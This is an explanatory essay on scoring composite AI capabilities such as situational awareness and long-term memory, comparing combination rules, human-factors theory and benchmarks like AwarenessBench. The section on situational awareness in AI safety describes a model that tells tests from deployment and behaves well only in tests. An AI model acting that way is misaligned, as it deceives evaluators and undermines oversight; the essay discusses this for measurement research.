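# Scoring AI systems on composite capabilities such as situational awareness and long-term memory

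## What a composite capability is and how one is turned into a score

A composite capability is an ability of an AI system that consists of several distinguishable abilities. One example is situational awareness, which is roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in, together with its use of that knowledge. Another is long-term memory, which is roughly the capacity to keep information from one occasion and use it on a later one. Developers, researchers and regulators who want to know how much of such a capability a system has mostly rely on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. The result is often a single number or a yes or no. To produce it, someone has to decide how to combine the separate abilities, and that decision can change which system ranks higher.

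### The vocabulary

An evaluator cannot observe a system's long-term memory directly and has to infer it from the system's answers, for example from whether it can state on Friday what a user told it on Monday. Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a *construct*. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the term to AI in *Position*, a paper on publishing AI test results item by item, and define a construct as a theoretical attribute that testers set out to measure but nobody can observe.

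A *component* is one of the abilities that make up a composite capability. For example, telling a test apart from ordinary use might be a component of situational awareness. A *test item* is a single scored question or task. For example, evaluators might ask a system, after thirty unrelated conversations, in which month the user planned to move house. The *pass mark* is the lowest score at which evaluators credit the system with the component. They might set it at 60 correct answers out of 100 for telling tests from ordinary use.

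The *combination rule* turns the component results into one verdict or score. An *all-components rule* requires a system to pass tests of memory for both facts and events to be credited with long-term memory, while an *any-component rule* requires only one of the two. Averaging the two results gives a *compensatory score*, in which strength on facts can offset weakness on events. Evaluators can instead publish the component scores side by side as a *profile*, such as 80 for facts and 45 for events.

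### One set of scores under different rules

Suppose an evaluator divides long-term memory into three components: recalling facts, recalling particular events, and replacing outdated information. Three hypothetical systems take the same tests, and the pass mark for each component is 60.

| System | Facts | Events | Updating | All components | Any component | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
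| A | 90 | 90 | 30 | fails | passes | 70 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | passes | passes | 65 |
| C | 95 | 20 | 20 | fails | passes | 45 |

Only B counts as having long-term memory if the evaluator requires every component, but all three do if one component is enough. If the evaluator averages the component scores, A ranks first, then B, then C.

The three calculations disagree on how the systems rank as well as on which ones pass. When every component has the same pass mark, the all-components verdict depends only on a system's lowest score and the any-component verdict only on its highest. The order is B (65), A (30), C (20) by lowest score and C (95), A (90), B (65) by highest. Each system therefore comes first on one of the three calculations, all of which use the same test results.

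Each of these summaries also loses information. A's average of 70 doesn't show its score of 30 on one component, which in practice might mean that the assistant keeps using an old address long after the user has moved. The all-components rule puts A, which misses one component, in the same class as C, which misses two. A profile keeps all nine numbers, but a reader who needs a verdict still has to apply some private rule to reach one.

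### Where the choices enter

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts such as ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI face the same task, and they adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in 2001. Its four levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. Wallach and colleagues illustrate the framework mainly with text that demeans social groups, but it also applies fairly easily to memory and situational awareness, and each level involves a choice about components.

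The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a term. For "memory", a psychologist may think first of recalling an episode, an engineer of a database that a chatbot consults, and a customer of not having to repeat herself. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that, for mathematical ability, a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. Two such people would also list different components for memory, and neither list would be wrong. The candidate components come from the background concept, so they depend on whose sense of the term is included.

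The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition, narrow enough to specify what evaluators will measure and why. It reduces the pool to a list. At this level, Wallach and colleagues ask for a set of *indicators*, which are variables that capture the observable signs of the concept, and a statement of how the indicators' values together yield a measurement. This statement is the combination rule described above. They therefore treat the rule as part of what the concept means, so a programmer who picks it at the end of the project is deciding part of the definition.

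Their own example uses addition. Each indicator counts one linguistic pattern, such as equating a group of people with an animal or a disease, and the sum of the counts is the extent of demeaning text in an output. Addition suits that concept well enough, since two such phrases are more demeaning text than one. It much less obviously suits memory. Adding up recall of facts and recall of events assumes that enough of one makes up for having none of the other, which a psychologist might reject.

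Wallach and colleagues note in a footnote that an indicator can itself be something nobody observes directly, in which case evaluators have to apply the whole framework again to the indicator. This is often true of the components of memory. Episodic memory, the memory for particular events and their context, is itself a construct with disputed meanings and different possible tests. A composite score can therefore depend on several smaller measurements, each of which can go wrong separately.

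The *measurement instrument* consists of the test items, the scoring instructions and the code that combines the results. Building it involves unstated choices about components. Suppose a test has 100 items, 45 on facts, 45 on events and 10 on updating, and the score is the percentage that a system gets right. System A now scores 84 instead of 70, because its weak component, updating, contributes only a tenth of the items. Nobody decided that updating matters less; items on it were perhaps harder to write. Branford and Kraft point to experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi (2025) showing that an average score hides weakness in subdomains with few items.

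Scoring can also involve plain errors. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a software bug that leaves one indicator out of the sum. They class this as a problem of *structural validity*, which requires that the rule for combining indicators match the theory of how they relate to the concept, and that the instrument carry out the rule. The bug violates only the second requirement, so fixing it would not correct a wrong rule.

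The *measurements* are the numbers evaluators get when they apply the instrument to particular systems. Evaluators must then choose how much of the detail to publish. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the consensus guideline that Jiang and colleagues cite, test developers who want readers to take one aggregate score as a meaningful summary should provide evidence, usually from a statistical analysis of the answers, that the items jointly reflect the intended construct. Nobody else can do that analysis from the total alone, which Jiang and colleagues compare to an exam average reported without the exam.

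Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often skip the systematised concept and go straight from a loose idea to a dataset and a metric. For a composite construct, this means that if nobody has written down how the components relate, the line of code that averages the results becomes the definition by default.

### What benchmark builders do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available picture of how common this is. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for mentions of benchmarks and language models, then screened the matches with a small language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers, kept 445 benchmarks, and answered the same questions about each one. Two reviewers independently assessed each paper in a random sample of 46,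 which gives some idea of how reliable the answers are.

| Question | Answers | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | yes 348, no 99 | 54% |
| Is the phenomenon composite or a single whole? | composite 278, single 166, other 10 | 59% |
| Do the authors measure its sub-elements separately? | yes 261, no 46, not applicable 144 | 61% |
| How do they aggregate the results? | no totals published | 87% |
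| Do they give scores for any subset of the task? | yes 363, no 91 | 71% |

(The counts in a row add up to slightly more than 445. For aggregation, where reviewers could give several answers, the agreement figure is the average overlap.)

Bean and colleagues report that 61.2% of the benchmarks measure composite phenomena and 36.5% measure single wholes. Finding a way across a two-dimensional map is a single whole, while "agentic capabilities" is a composite, which one benchmark divides into recognising intent, alignment and producing structured output. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, and reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested.

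The figure for definitions is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper contained one. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, the reviewers' agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Apparently experts cannot easily tell whether a benchmark paper contains a definition, which gives some support to Wallach and colleagues' complaint. Corrected agreement on whether a benchmark was composite or single was higher, at 0.38, so it is probably safe to say that most benchmarks are composite, but not to give the share to a decimal place.

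The remaining rows show that 261 of the 307 benchmarks to which the question of sub-elements applied measured them separately, and about 80% gave subscores. A subscore need not be a component score, however, because the reviewers counted a breakdown by any subset, including difficulty. For example, WebShop is a simulated online shop in which a system has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Its reviewer classed the target as a composite of language understanding and sequential decision-making, but the WebShop paper breaks results down by whether the purchase matched on attributes, options, price and product type. Those numbers are useful, but a reader cannot tell from them whether a purchase failed because the system misunderstood or because it decided badly, and the reviewer recorded that the sub-elements were not separate.

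The reviewers agreed well with each other on how benchmarks combined their results, which is the most important question for composite constructs, but the paper gives no totals. The coded data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, contain entries for eleven benchmarks. Nine list "simple mean" as the method of aggregation, and one leaves it blank. The eleventh, TGEA, a dataset of errors in machine-written Chinese, is a profile because it reports a separate metric for each of its five subtasks and no overall score. Eleven entries are far too few for a percentage. They are consistent with the suspicion that people use averages when they haven't considered how to combine results, but they cannot establish it.

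Bean and colleagues recommend that authors identify any sub-components and measure each separately, though they accept that combining several measures of one concept can help when no single measure is adequate. Their checklist also includes giving a rationale for the chosen metric, but it has no item on how to combine the sub-components. The review covers papers up to 2024, and they say it may miss benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

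### The decisions in order

Scoring a composite capability involves settling six things. Wallach and colleagues warn that the process is seldom linear, and that people will often have to go back and revise the definition because of cost or feasibility.

1. Which components the construct has, given what the score is for.
2. What counts as the system under test. A language model on its own and the same model with a file of notes that it can write and reread may get very different memory scores.
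3. Which items test each component, how many there are of each, and whether to add tasks that a system can do only by using several components together.
4. Which combination rule to apply: all components, any one, some number of them, an average, or none, with a profile in its place. The arithmetic happens after the tests, but the choice belongs with the definition, and evaluators should write it down before they see any results. In the example above, anyone who chose the rule afterwards could have chosen the winner.
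5. Where to put the pass marks, if the rule needs them. Raise the mark in the example from 60 to 70 and B, until then the only system to pass on every component, no longer passes on any.
6. How to check the outcome, which includes asking whether the component scores relate to one another as the definition implies and whether the combined score predicts anything outside the test.

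## Choosing the components of situational awareness

Situational awareness has two established meanings, and they call for different components. Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex machines use the term for a person's understanding of what is happening around them. In AI safety, it means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Benchmark builders have used both, sometimes in the same benchmark, so a reader can't tell from a test's name which meaning it covers.

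### Endsley's three levels

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, mostly write "situation awareness". Their most influential account is a 1995 paper by the engineer Mica Endsley, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Endsley divides awareness into three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the relevant elements of the environment. At level 2, the person comprehends what they mean for his or her goals, and at level 3, projects what they will do in the near future. A pilot might notice another aircraft at her altitude, understand that the two courses cross, and expect the aircraft to meet in about a minute.

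Each level normally depends on the one below it. A pilot who misreads another aircraft's altitude will probably misjudge the danger too. But a pilot who perceives everything correctly without reaching the higher levels still has some awareness, so the theory doesn't by itself justify an all-components rule. It doesn't obviously support an average either, because perfect perception hardly makes up for failing to foresee a collision.

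Endsley separates awareness from the decision that follows it. A pilot who sees a collision coming may still turn the wrong way because she was poorly trained, and one who has noticed nothing may turn the right way by luck. Anyone who judged awareness by the outcome would get both cases wrong, and wouldn't know whether to improve the display or the training.

She also distinguishes awareness from the processes that produce it, such as attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once). She defines awareness as the knowledge someone has at a given moment. An expert may gain it by recognising a familiar pattern and a beginner by struggling to keep six numbers in mind, but both can end up knowing the same thing. A test of memory span would give them different scores even though their awareness was equal.

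The three levels dominate the field, but researchers still disagree about what situational awareness is. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews that cover at least 477 studies, found that all 14 referred to Endsley's definition. It also describes rival views. Some researchers see awareness as a continuous loop, in which a person's expectations guide what she looks at and what she sees then changes her expectations. Others attribute awareness to a whole system of people, instruments and displays instead of to any one person. On that view, a chatbot and the sensor software that supplies its data would share one awareness, so an evaluator would need to test them together.

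### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Endsley's own test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), is known as a freeze-probe test. Researchers first work out what an operator needs to know to do her job. They then write questions about it at all three levels, such as where the nearest aircraft is, which aircraft is a threat, and which pair will come too close if nobody intervenes. While the operator works in a simulator, the researchers stop the simulation at moments she cannot predict, blank the screens, and ask her some of the questions. They compare her answers with the simulator's record and resume the simulation.

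An alternative is to ask people how aware they were. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared the best-known self-rating scale with probe questions found no significant correlation between them. Endsley explains that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well may also rate their awareness more highly. Of the 38 measurement tools in the review, SAGAT was among those with the most extensive evidence of validity. The reviewers say it may be the best current practice but note concerns about how easy it is to use.

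SAGAT produces answers about many different things, so researchers still have to decide whether to combine them into one score. Suppose a new cockpit display raises correct answers about nearby traffic from 50% to 70% and lowers correct answers about fuel from 80% to 60%. The display has moved the pilots' attention from fuel to traffic, but the average is 65% with either display, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the new one had made no difference.

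That example concerns *sensitivity*, a measure's ability to detect a real difference between conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares SAGAT with a rival technique called SPAM on sensitivity and on how well each predicts performance. In SPAM, operators answer questions while the displays stay visible, and the speed of their answers counts. A combined score can have poor sensitivity even if every question in it is a good one, which is a reason to look at the separate answers before adding them up.

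### The meaning in AI safety

In AI safety, a model has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model, can tell whether it is being trained, tested or *deployed* (put into ordinary use by customers), and uses that knowledge. The three candidate components are therefore self-knowledge, recognition of the current stage, and use of that knowledge. Safety researchers care about them because a model that could tell a test from deployment could behave well only in tests, leading its evaluators to overrate its safety.

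A system can be aware in one sense but not the other. A warehouse robot might track every shelf, person and forklift around it and predict where each will be in five seconds, but have no information about how its developers trained it. A chatbot might correctly state what kind of system it is and suspect that the current question comes from an evaluator, but have no moving surroundings to track.

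Endsley's levels can still be applied to the chatbot, with the model's own circumstances as the environment. It might register that a question comes with four lettered options (perception), conclude that this is probably an evaluation (comprehension), and expect its answers to affect whether the developer releases it (projection). The main difference is that the AI safety definition includes acting on the knowledge, whereas Endsley assigns action to a later stage. A model that recognised every test but never changed its behaviour would be fully aware by Endsley's standard and only partly aware by the AI safety definition.

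*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a third definition, which classifies awareness by its object. Self-awareness is a model's processing of information about itself, and situational awareness is its processing of information about the environment, excluding people and other models. This splits the safety concept of situational awareness in two. A model's knowledge that it is a language model counts as self-awareness, while its knowledge that it is being tested counts as situational awareness.

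### Three benchmarks with little in common

Tang, Chu and colleagues (2024) adopted Endsley's structure almost unchanged in *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models*. Their SA-Bench has three tiers: environment perception, situation comprehension and future projection. They tested models including GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Qwen1.5 and found substantial gaps between the best models and humans. Those three models are now old, so the gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

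*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a wargame to test strategic reasoning. Its section on situational awareness has 424 multiple-choice questions drawn from replays of real matches on a Chinese wargaming platform. The benchmark divides situational awareness into target recognition (which terrain and forces are present), relationship recognition (how the units relate to one another in space and function) and overall situation analysis (who is threatening whom, and who has the advantage). Volunteers from military academies and gaming communities took the same test as four models that accept images.

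| | Environment | Identifying units | Relations between units | Units and key points | Comparing forces | Situation analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 72.1 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 85.9 | 79.9 |
| Doubao-v1 | 57.9 | 59.3 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 62.2 | 29.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 43.8 | 65.3 | 43.7 | 69.2 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 44.0 |
| GLM-4V | 23.3 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 15.0 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 27.0 |
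| Qwen-VL-Plus | 45.4 | 45.4 | 14.7 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 26.4 |

The overall score equals the plain average of the six columns. Doubao-v1 scores more than 30 points higher overall than GLM-4V, yet GLM-4V did better on situation analysis, which Yin and colleagues regard as the culmination of situational awareness. That reversal is weak evidence, because the four models' scores in that column are all multiples of 1/24. This is consistent with a set of 24 questions, and if there were 24, GLM-4V led by only two. The 48-point gap between GLM-4V and the humans is much harder to explain by chance.

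AwarenessBench lists four components of situational awareness. The next table matches them with those in the other two lists, though some matches are only approximate.

| What the system has to do | SA-Bench | WGSR-Bench | AwarenessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive what is there | environment perception | target recognition | none |
| Understand what it means | situation comprehension | relationship recognition, overall situation analysis | causal inference |
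| Foresee what will happen | future projection | part of overall situation analysis | none |
| Decide what to do | none | a separate test, outside situational awareness | dynamic planning |
| Recognise misuse | none | none | misuse understanding |
| Tell a test from deployment | none | none | stage judgement |

The lists overlap only in the second row, and even there the tasks are very different. A question in WGSR-Bench might ask whether one unit is north of another on a battlefield, while the causal items in AwarenessBench are about causes and effects described in a passage of text. AwarenessBench counts planning as part of situational awareness, but WGSR-Bench treats it as separate. Only AwarenessBench tests whether a model can recognise an evaluation, which is the ability that safety researchers worry about most. A reader who sees a high score for "situational awareness" on one of these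 benchmarks therefore learns almost nothing about how the model would do on the other two.

### What AwarenessBench tests

AwarenessBench is the broadest of the three. Li and colleagues assembled 14,381 items for 15 abilities, which they call cognitive functions, in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Function | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Meta-monitoring | solves a problem that contains irrelevant conditions, then lists the ones it used |
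| | Meta-evaluation | gives its confidence in an answer as a percentage |
| | Meta-reporting | rates itself on a questionnaire written for people |
| Self-awareness | Knowledge boundary | says whether it can solve a question that it also has to answer |
| | Minimal self | rejects plans that are impossible for it, such as relying on good looks |
| | Self-recognition | picks the passage that it is more likely to have written |
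| | Self-image | answers a personal question ten times, with credit for consistency |
| Social awareness | Theory of mind | works out what one character thinks another believes |
| | Pragmatic reasoning | infers what a speaker implies |
| | Cultural norms | judges whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country |
| | Social cue recognition | infers how someone in a social situation appears |
| Situational awareness | Causal inference | answers questions about causes and effects in a text |
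| | Misuse understanding | chooses the appropriate behaviours in a described case |
| | Dynamic planning | gives the steps that lead from one arrangement of blocks to another |
| | Stage judgement | says whether it is in deployment, fine-tuning, evaluation or another stage |

AwarenessBench takes all its items for minimal self, self-recognition and stage judgement from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024). Those items were written to measure one construct, situational awareness, but AwarenessBench divides them between two and counts two of the three functions towards self-awareness. Anyone using AwarenessBench to measure situational awareness in the safety sense would do better to use these three function scores than the score labelled situational awareness.

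The researchers tested 18 models and averaged each model's function scores within each dimension, then averaged the four dimension scores. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and was the only model above 50 on every function. DeepSeek-R1 came second with 64.2 and GPT-5 Thinking third with 63.6. Small or older models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-8B generally did worst. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and more advanced models tended to score higher, so the best current systems would probably score above 66.1.

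The models' average gain over random guessing varied by dimension. It was 3.69 times the guessing score on misuse understanding, but only 0.62 times on minimal self and 0.44 times on cultural norms. Li and colleagues also point out that the models' scores varied more on each dimension (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than overall (6.5), and they take this as a sign that no single dimension dominates. That inference is weaker than it looks, because an average of several imperfectly related scores usually varies less than the scores themselves, whatever they measure. The figures do support the advice to look at the dimensions separately.

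They also argue that awareness is distinct from general ability, because models with similar results elsewhere can differ widely on their benchmark. Their example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which have nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. They report that the two models are 24.2 points apart in awareness. But the reported scores on the full benchmark span only 20.3 points, so the 24.2-point gap cannot come from them. It might come from a smaller set of items, or it might be a mistake.

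### The comparison with people

Because 14,381 questions are too many for one person to answer, Li and colleagues selected 153, which take about five hours. Twelve engineers averaged 66.7 on them, twelve PhD students 65.8 and twelve high-school students 62.7. The models scored from 42.3 to 66.8 on the same questions, with a median of 57.9.

The best model of 2025 performed about as well as the engineers, while the typical model was clearly behind all three groups. This is a fairer description than the one in the paper's summary, which says that the best model surpasses the human averages. The model's lead over the engineers is a tenth of a point, in a comparison with twelve people.

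The researchers left out minimal self and self-image, which they judged impossible to transfer to humans. People in a pilot found self-recognition and misuse understanding so easy that the researchers fixed the human score for both at 100. Both functions apparently stayed in the comparison, because the paper says models beat all three groups on 9 functions, or 69.2% of the total, which makes the total 13.

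This matters most for self-awareness. Two of its four functions were dropped, and every person was given a perfect score on a third, recognising their own writing, so the 36 participants were tested only on knowledge boundary. The paper's most striking gap is in this dimension, where the weakest human group beat the median model by 50.6%, and part of that gap comes from the automatic perfect scores. The corresponding gap in metacognition, 18.1%, doesn't have this problem because none of its three functions was dropped or fixed.

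Li and colleagues report two further results that are hard to reconcile. In one, the median model beat the human groups on only one function, stage judgement, which is not part of social awareness. In the other, the median model beat the best human result on social awareness by 26.9%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither result is a good basis for comparing typical models with people on social awareness.

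It is odd to count humans as losing on stage judgement, since people are never fine-tuned or deployed. Their scores measure at most how well they classify prompts written for a machine, which is different from knowing their own situation.

The finding that people are much more consistent than models may also be partly an effect of averaging. Across the functions, human scores spread over 9.44 points on average and model scores over 45.27, but the human spread is among three group averages and the model spread is among 18 individual models. Averaging twelve people removes most of the differences between them, so the human spread would be smaller even if individual people varied as much as models do.

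### A test for admitting a component

Li and colleagues chose functions that met three criteria. Each function had to shape a model's behaviour without depending entirely on specialist knowledge, cognitive scientists had to treat it as a component of awareness, and AI researchers had to be actively studying it. Only the second criterion helps show whether a function is a component of awareness. The first would also admit many causes and effects of awareness, and the third mainly reflects what people have found interesting or convenient to study.

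A stricter test is to imagine a system that has everything else in the definition and lacks only the candidate. The candidate is a component if that system would lack some or all of situational awareness. Otherwise, the candidate is at most a cause or an effect of situational awareness.

Something can be necessary for situational awareness in practice without being part of its definition. A pilot who paid no attention would notice nothing, so in practice she would lack awareness. But if she got the same knowledge another way, perhaps from a colleague, she would be just as aware. Attention is therefore a cause of awareness. We can identify an effect by keeping the knowledge fixed and imagining that the candidate fails. A well-informed pilot who turns the wrong way still knows what is going on, so the turn is an effect.

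On a strict reading of "absent", the whole construct must vanish whenever a component is missing. Every component is then necessary, and the all-components rule follows. Endsley's third level, projection, would fail this test, since a pilot who perceives and understands the traffic but predicts it badly is not wholly unaware. On a weaker reading, only part of the construct has to be missing, and projection passes. The weaker reading is better for drawing up a list because it leaves open whether to require every component or score by degree.

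Dynamic planning should come off the list because, in Endsley's sense, it is a decision that awareness supports. In the AwarenessBench items, the prompt gives the arrangement of some blocks and a goal, and the model has to produce a sequence of moves. A model with nothing missing from its perception, comprehension or projection could track every block and correctly predict what any single move would change, yet still fail the item because it is poor at searching through long sequences of moves.

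Planning requires some projection, and an evaluator could test projection alone by supplying a sequence of moves and asking where the blocks end up. The safety definition leaves more room for planning because it includes using what the model knows, but these items still don't qualify because the blocks have nothing to do with the model's own circumstances. A qualifying item might require a plan that works only if the model takes into account that it can't remember earlier conversations.

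Stage judgement gives the opposite result. A model may describe its own architecture and training accurately but treat every prompt, including obvious tests, as coming from a customer. By the safety definition, this model lacks a central part of situational awareness, so stage judgement is a component. It is not a component in Endsley's sense, because a pilot in a simulator may know that the flight isn't real, but knowing this doesn't help her understand the simulated traffic. At most, it would be one of many facts a researcher could ask about if it mattered to the operator's goals.

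Stage judgement passes the test for being a component, but some items may not measure it well. Li and colleagues say that some stage-judgement items may need new answer keys for models built to play roles. The right answer depends on where and how the model is running, so an evaluator who uses one key for every system may mark a correct answer wrong.

Self-recognition is a less clear case. A woman who cannot pick out an essay she wrote ten years ago still knows who she is, and a model that cannot identify its own prose may still know that it is a model and that it is being tested. Recognising its own writing could be useful to a model, for example in telling its earlier notes from a stranger's. By this test, though, self-recognition looks more like an additional skill than a part of situational awareness, so excluding it seems right even for the safety sense of the term.

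### Is the concept circular?

Some human-factors researchers have objected to the concept of situation awareness. If the term were only a label for doing well, searching for the right components would be a waste of time.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon but warned against treating it as a cause. An investigator may say that a pilot hit a mountain because she lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that she lost it, which is circular. Flach argued that using the term as a description encourages research into how a machine's design affects what its operators do, whereas treating it as a cause ends the search for an explanation too early.

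The same mistake is easy to make with a benchmark. Suppose a model gets a low score for situational awareness because it fails most stage-judgement items. If a developer then says the model failed to notice a test because its situational awareness is low, she is explaining the failure with an average that includes it. She would need a separate cause, such as training data with few descriptions of evaluations.

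Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader criticism of *folk models*, everyday notions that researchers have adopted as if they were scientific. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop paying attention when automation works well. They objected that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large construct into measurable parts, that no result could show these models to be false, and that people apply them to situations they were not intended for. They proposed studying features of performance and relying less on inferred states of mind.

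In reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, with computer models as a supplement. They also held that these constructs are distinct from performance and that claims about them can be shown to be false.

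A freeze-probe test records a pilot's answers before anyone knows how the flight ends, so a researcher can predict that pilots with better answers will avoid more conflicts, and the prediction can fail. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. If the two were the same thing, one would expect a much stronger association. The result is evidence that they are distinct, but not proof, because unreliable tests would also weaken the association.

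So researchers can answer the charge of circularity well wherever they measure awareness separately from the outcome they want to explain. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about labels is harder to dismiss, at least for some benchmarks. One of the three components of situational awareness in WGSR-Bench is overall situation analysis, which is nearly the whole construct under another name. Doubao-v1 scored 29.2 on this component, but a developer who wanted to improve that score would first have to find out whether the model had miscounted the forces, misread the map or misunderstood the objective.

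## Choosing the components of long-term memory

Memory is easier to divide than situational awareness, because brain damage sometimes destroys one kind of memory and spares the rest. But psychologists have divided it in several ways, and the four accounts below lead to different components and ways of combining them.

### Stores that differ in duration

In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed that information passes through three stores. A sensory register holds what a person has just seen or heard, usually for a few seconds at most. A short-term store holds a handful of items for up to about half a minute, or longer if the person rehearses them, and a long-term store holds information more or less permanently. A woman who repeats a phone number to herself until she can dial it is using the short-term store, and if she still knows the number a week later, it has reached the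 long-term store.

On this account, long-term memory is a single store, so evaluators have no components to combine. However, every test item has to be one that nobody can answer from the short-term store.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks, most of them adapted from psychology, to 50 people and nine language models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks. In some tasks, people answered questions about a passage they could no longer see, so they probably needed long-term memory. Models in the standard condition still had the passage in their *context*, the text a model can read while it answers, so the same questions tested different things in people and models. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer from at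 most four short notes, their scores generally moved closer to human ones.

### Facts and episodes

In 1972, Endel Tulving divided long-term memory by content into *semantic memory*, which holds facts, and *episodic memory*, which holds events a person has lived through. Knowing that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal is semantic memory, while remembering an afternoon there is episodic memory.

Semantic memory also includes facts about oneself, such as which city one was born in (DeChant, 2025, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*). By the same reasoning, an assistant has a semantic memory of its user if it knows she is a vegetarian but has no record of the conversation in which she said so. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a memory system for language agents, describes the memory of such agents as still mainly semantic. Testing an agent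 only on facts about its user would not reveal this limitation.

A person can lose memory for events and still keep most of their knowledge of facts. Davies and Clayton (2024) describe one such case, the musician Clive Wearing, in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* A virus effectively destroyed his hippocampus, a brain structure essential for episodic memory. He forgets events within seconds, but he can hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, and his knowledge of facts is largely intact.

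Wearing clearly has some kind of long-term memory, but an evaluator who required memory for both facts and events would have to say he has none. This is a good reason not to use the all-components rule to decide whether someone has long-term memory at all. A family looking for an assistant to manage its medical appointments might reasonably require both, but that requirement would come from the job, not from the theory of memory.

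The separation isn't complete, however. Davies and Clayton point out that people build memories of events on general knowledge. Someone who remembers a trip to the shops relies on knowing what shops are and that customers pay. A system might therefore fail an episodic item because it lacks background knowledge, even if it has kept a good record of the event.

### Skills without the lessons

Larry Squire instead divided long-term memory into *declarative* and *non-declarative* memory. Declarative memory is memory whose contents a person can bring to mind and usually describe, and it includes both of Tulving's kinds. Non-declarative memory shows up only in behaviour and includes skills, habits and simple conditioning.

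Evidence for the division came from a 1980 study in which Neal Cohen and Squire trained patients with amnesia to read words in mirror writing. The patients improved about as fast as people with normal memory and kept the skill for at least three months, although they remembered the training sessions poorly. If the researchers had asked only about the sessions, they would have concluded that the patients had learned very little.

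Evaluators who want to include skills therefore have to measure improvement. They might give a system the same kind of spreadsheet task every day for a week and count its errors each day, without asking it to recall earlier sessions.

Adding skills to the list of components makes the any-component rule much too generous. A spam filter that adapts to its owner's corrections would pass, because it keeps something from one occasion and uses it on another. Any language model straight out of training would pass too. As DeChant observes, most machine-learning research already concerns semantic or procedural memory (memory for how to do something) under other names. An evaluator interested in what a system learns in use needs a definition that excludes what it learned in training. DeChant defines episodic memory in AI this way, restricting it to events after deployment.

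### Storing and retrieving

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities is based on correlations between people's scores on many ability tests. Recent versions separate how efficiently people store new information from how fluently they retrieve what they already know. A psychologist might test storage by teaching someone pairs of names and faces and asking her to recall the pairs later, and fluency by asking her to list as many animals as she can in a minute. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a similar division to score AI systems, though the structure of human abilities may not carry over to machines.

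This theory treats both abilities as matters of degree, so it fits graded scores better than a pass-or-fail verdict. It also divides memory into stages, storage and retrieval, and remembering any one thing takes both. Facts and skills, by contrast, are kinds of memory, and a person can have either without the other.

If an assistant writes 90% of the important facts to a file but finds the right entry only half the time, it will answer about 45% of questions correctly, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Averaging the two stages gives 70%, which greatly overstates how well the assistant remembers. Testing the stages separately does show a developer what to repair.

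### What the jays remembered

Scrub jays hide food and dig it up later. In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test whether an animal could remember what happened, where, and when for a particular event. The birds prefer wax moth larvae to peanuts, but the larvae rot while the peanuts keep.

Each jay hid one food in one half of a tray of sand while a cover blocked the other half. It hid the other food in the remaining half 120 hours later, and after another four hours it could search the whole tray, so the larvae had been there for either 4 or 124 hours. One group had learned in earlier trials that old larvae are inedible. A second group had always found them fresh, because the researchers replaced them, and a third had found the old ones missing, as if another bird had stolen them. Before the test, the researchers removed all the food and changed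 the sand so that the birds could not see or smell where the food had been.

| What the birds had learned | Searched for larvae first after 4 hours | Searched for larvae first after 124 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Old larvae are rotten | 80% | 0% |
| Old larvae are still fresh | 100% | 100% |
| Old larvae are gone | 100% | 71% |

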